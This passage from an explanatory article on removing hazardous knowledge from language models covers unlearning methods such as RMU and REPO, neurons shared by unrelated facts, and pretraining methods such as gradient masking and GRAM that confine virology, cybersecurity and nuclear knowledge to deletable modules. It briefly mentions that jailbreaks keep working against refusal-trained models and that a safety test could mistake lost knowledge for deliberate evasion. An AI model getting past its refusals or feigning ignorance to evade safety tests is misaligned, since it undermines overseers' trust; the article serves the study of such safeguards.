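Llama's score of 0.00 in the table almost certainly means that its general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, because the combined score can otherwise be zero only if the model answers every hazardous question correctly. An existing variant of RMU had the same result on Mistral. Such a model may have lost the hazardous facts, but only along with nearly everything else.

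The damage is usually smaller. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes an addition to existing unlearning methods that raised the average scores for both forgetting and retention on TOFU from about 0.75 to 0.90 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It also improved results in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but these tended to lose facts they should have kept.

One reason for such losses is that unrelated facts share neurons. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Removing that neuron to make the model forget the tool could also weaken its knowledge of the Bible. In another of their examples, described by 新智元, the researchers intervened on the neurons behind the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred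 Years of Solitude*, and the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. So a model that has lost a fact may give a confident wrong answer based on what remains, which a safety test could mistake for deliberate evasion.

REPO barely affected performance on ordinary tests. Gemma-2B scored 41.8% on a general knowledge exam before REPO and 42.2% after. But the exam doesn't test the abilities most at risk, which are those closest to the deleted content, such as recognising insults.

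### Confining knowledge during pretraining

If unlearning fails because a model has already mixed dangerous knowledge with its other knowledge, developers could try to keep the two separate from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project announced on Anthropic's alignment blog in December 2025, confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters so that developers can easily remove it after training. Its technique, selective gradient masking, stops dangerous text from changing the other parameters.

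Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), a related method from 2026. The researchers add neurons to every layer and divide them into modules, one for each category of sensitive knowledge. The model trains as usual on ordinary text. On text about virology, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next token, but training updates only the virology module. Afterwards, a developer can delete that module or keep it for trusted users. With four categories, one training run gives 16 (2⁴) possible versions of the model.

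The team, from AE Studio and Anthropic, first tested GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic. With any one topic switched off, a small model performed almost the same as a model that had never trained on stories about that topic. They then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering that subject's text out of the training data, without hurting general performance. GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes the team tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

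They also retrained the models on a small amount of the missing material. GRAM, which acts during pretraining, resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, whereas a small amount of retraining easily restored knowledge that an unlearning technique had suppressed after pretraining. GRAM's result comes close to meeting the definition of removal used here, because the models trained on filtered data serve as controls that never saw the material. The results also suggest that it matters whether a method acts during pretraining or on a finished model.

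In *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, a newsletter about the project, AE Studio says that models trained to refuse still contain the dangerous knowledge, "which is why jailbreaks keep working", though the team does not present these experiments as a test of refusal training. But neither a successful jailbreak nor retraining that undoes refusals shows by itself that the answers are accurate.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models or tested it at the scale of leading models. The GRAM experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform dangerous tasks. Some abilities may also depend so heavily on general knowledge that no method could separate the two cleanly.

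Dispositions such as rudeness could be especially difficult to isolate in a module. A developer can sort scientific papers by subject and send those on virology to one module, but insults appear in texts about every subject and use words that also appear in harmless sentences. Anthropic's four categories were all areas of knowledge or skill, so the experiments do not show whether a module could hold a model's tendency to be rude.
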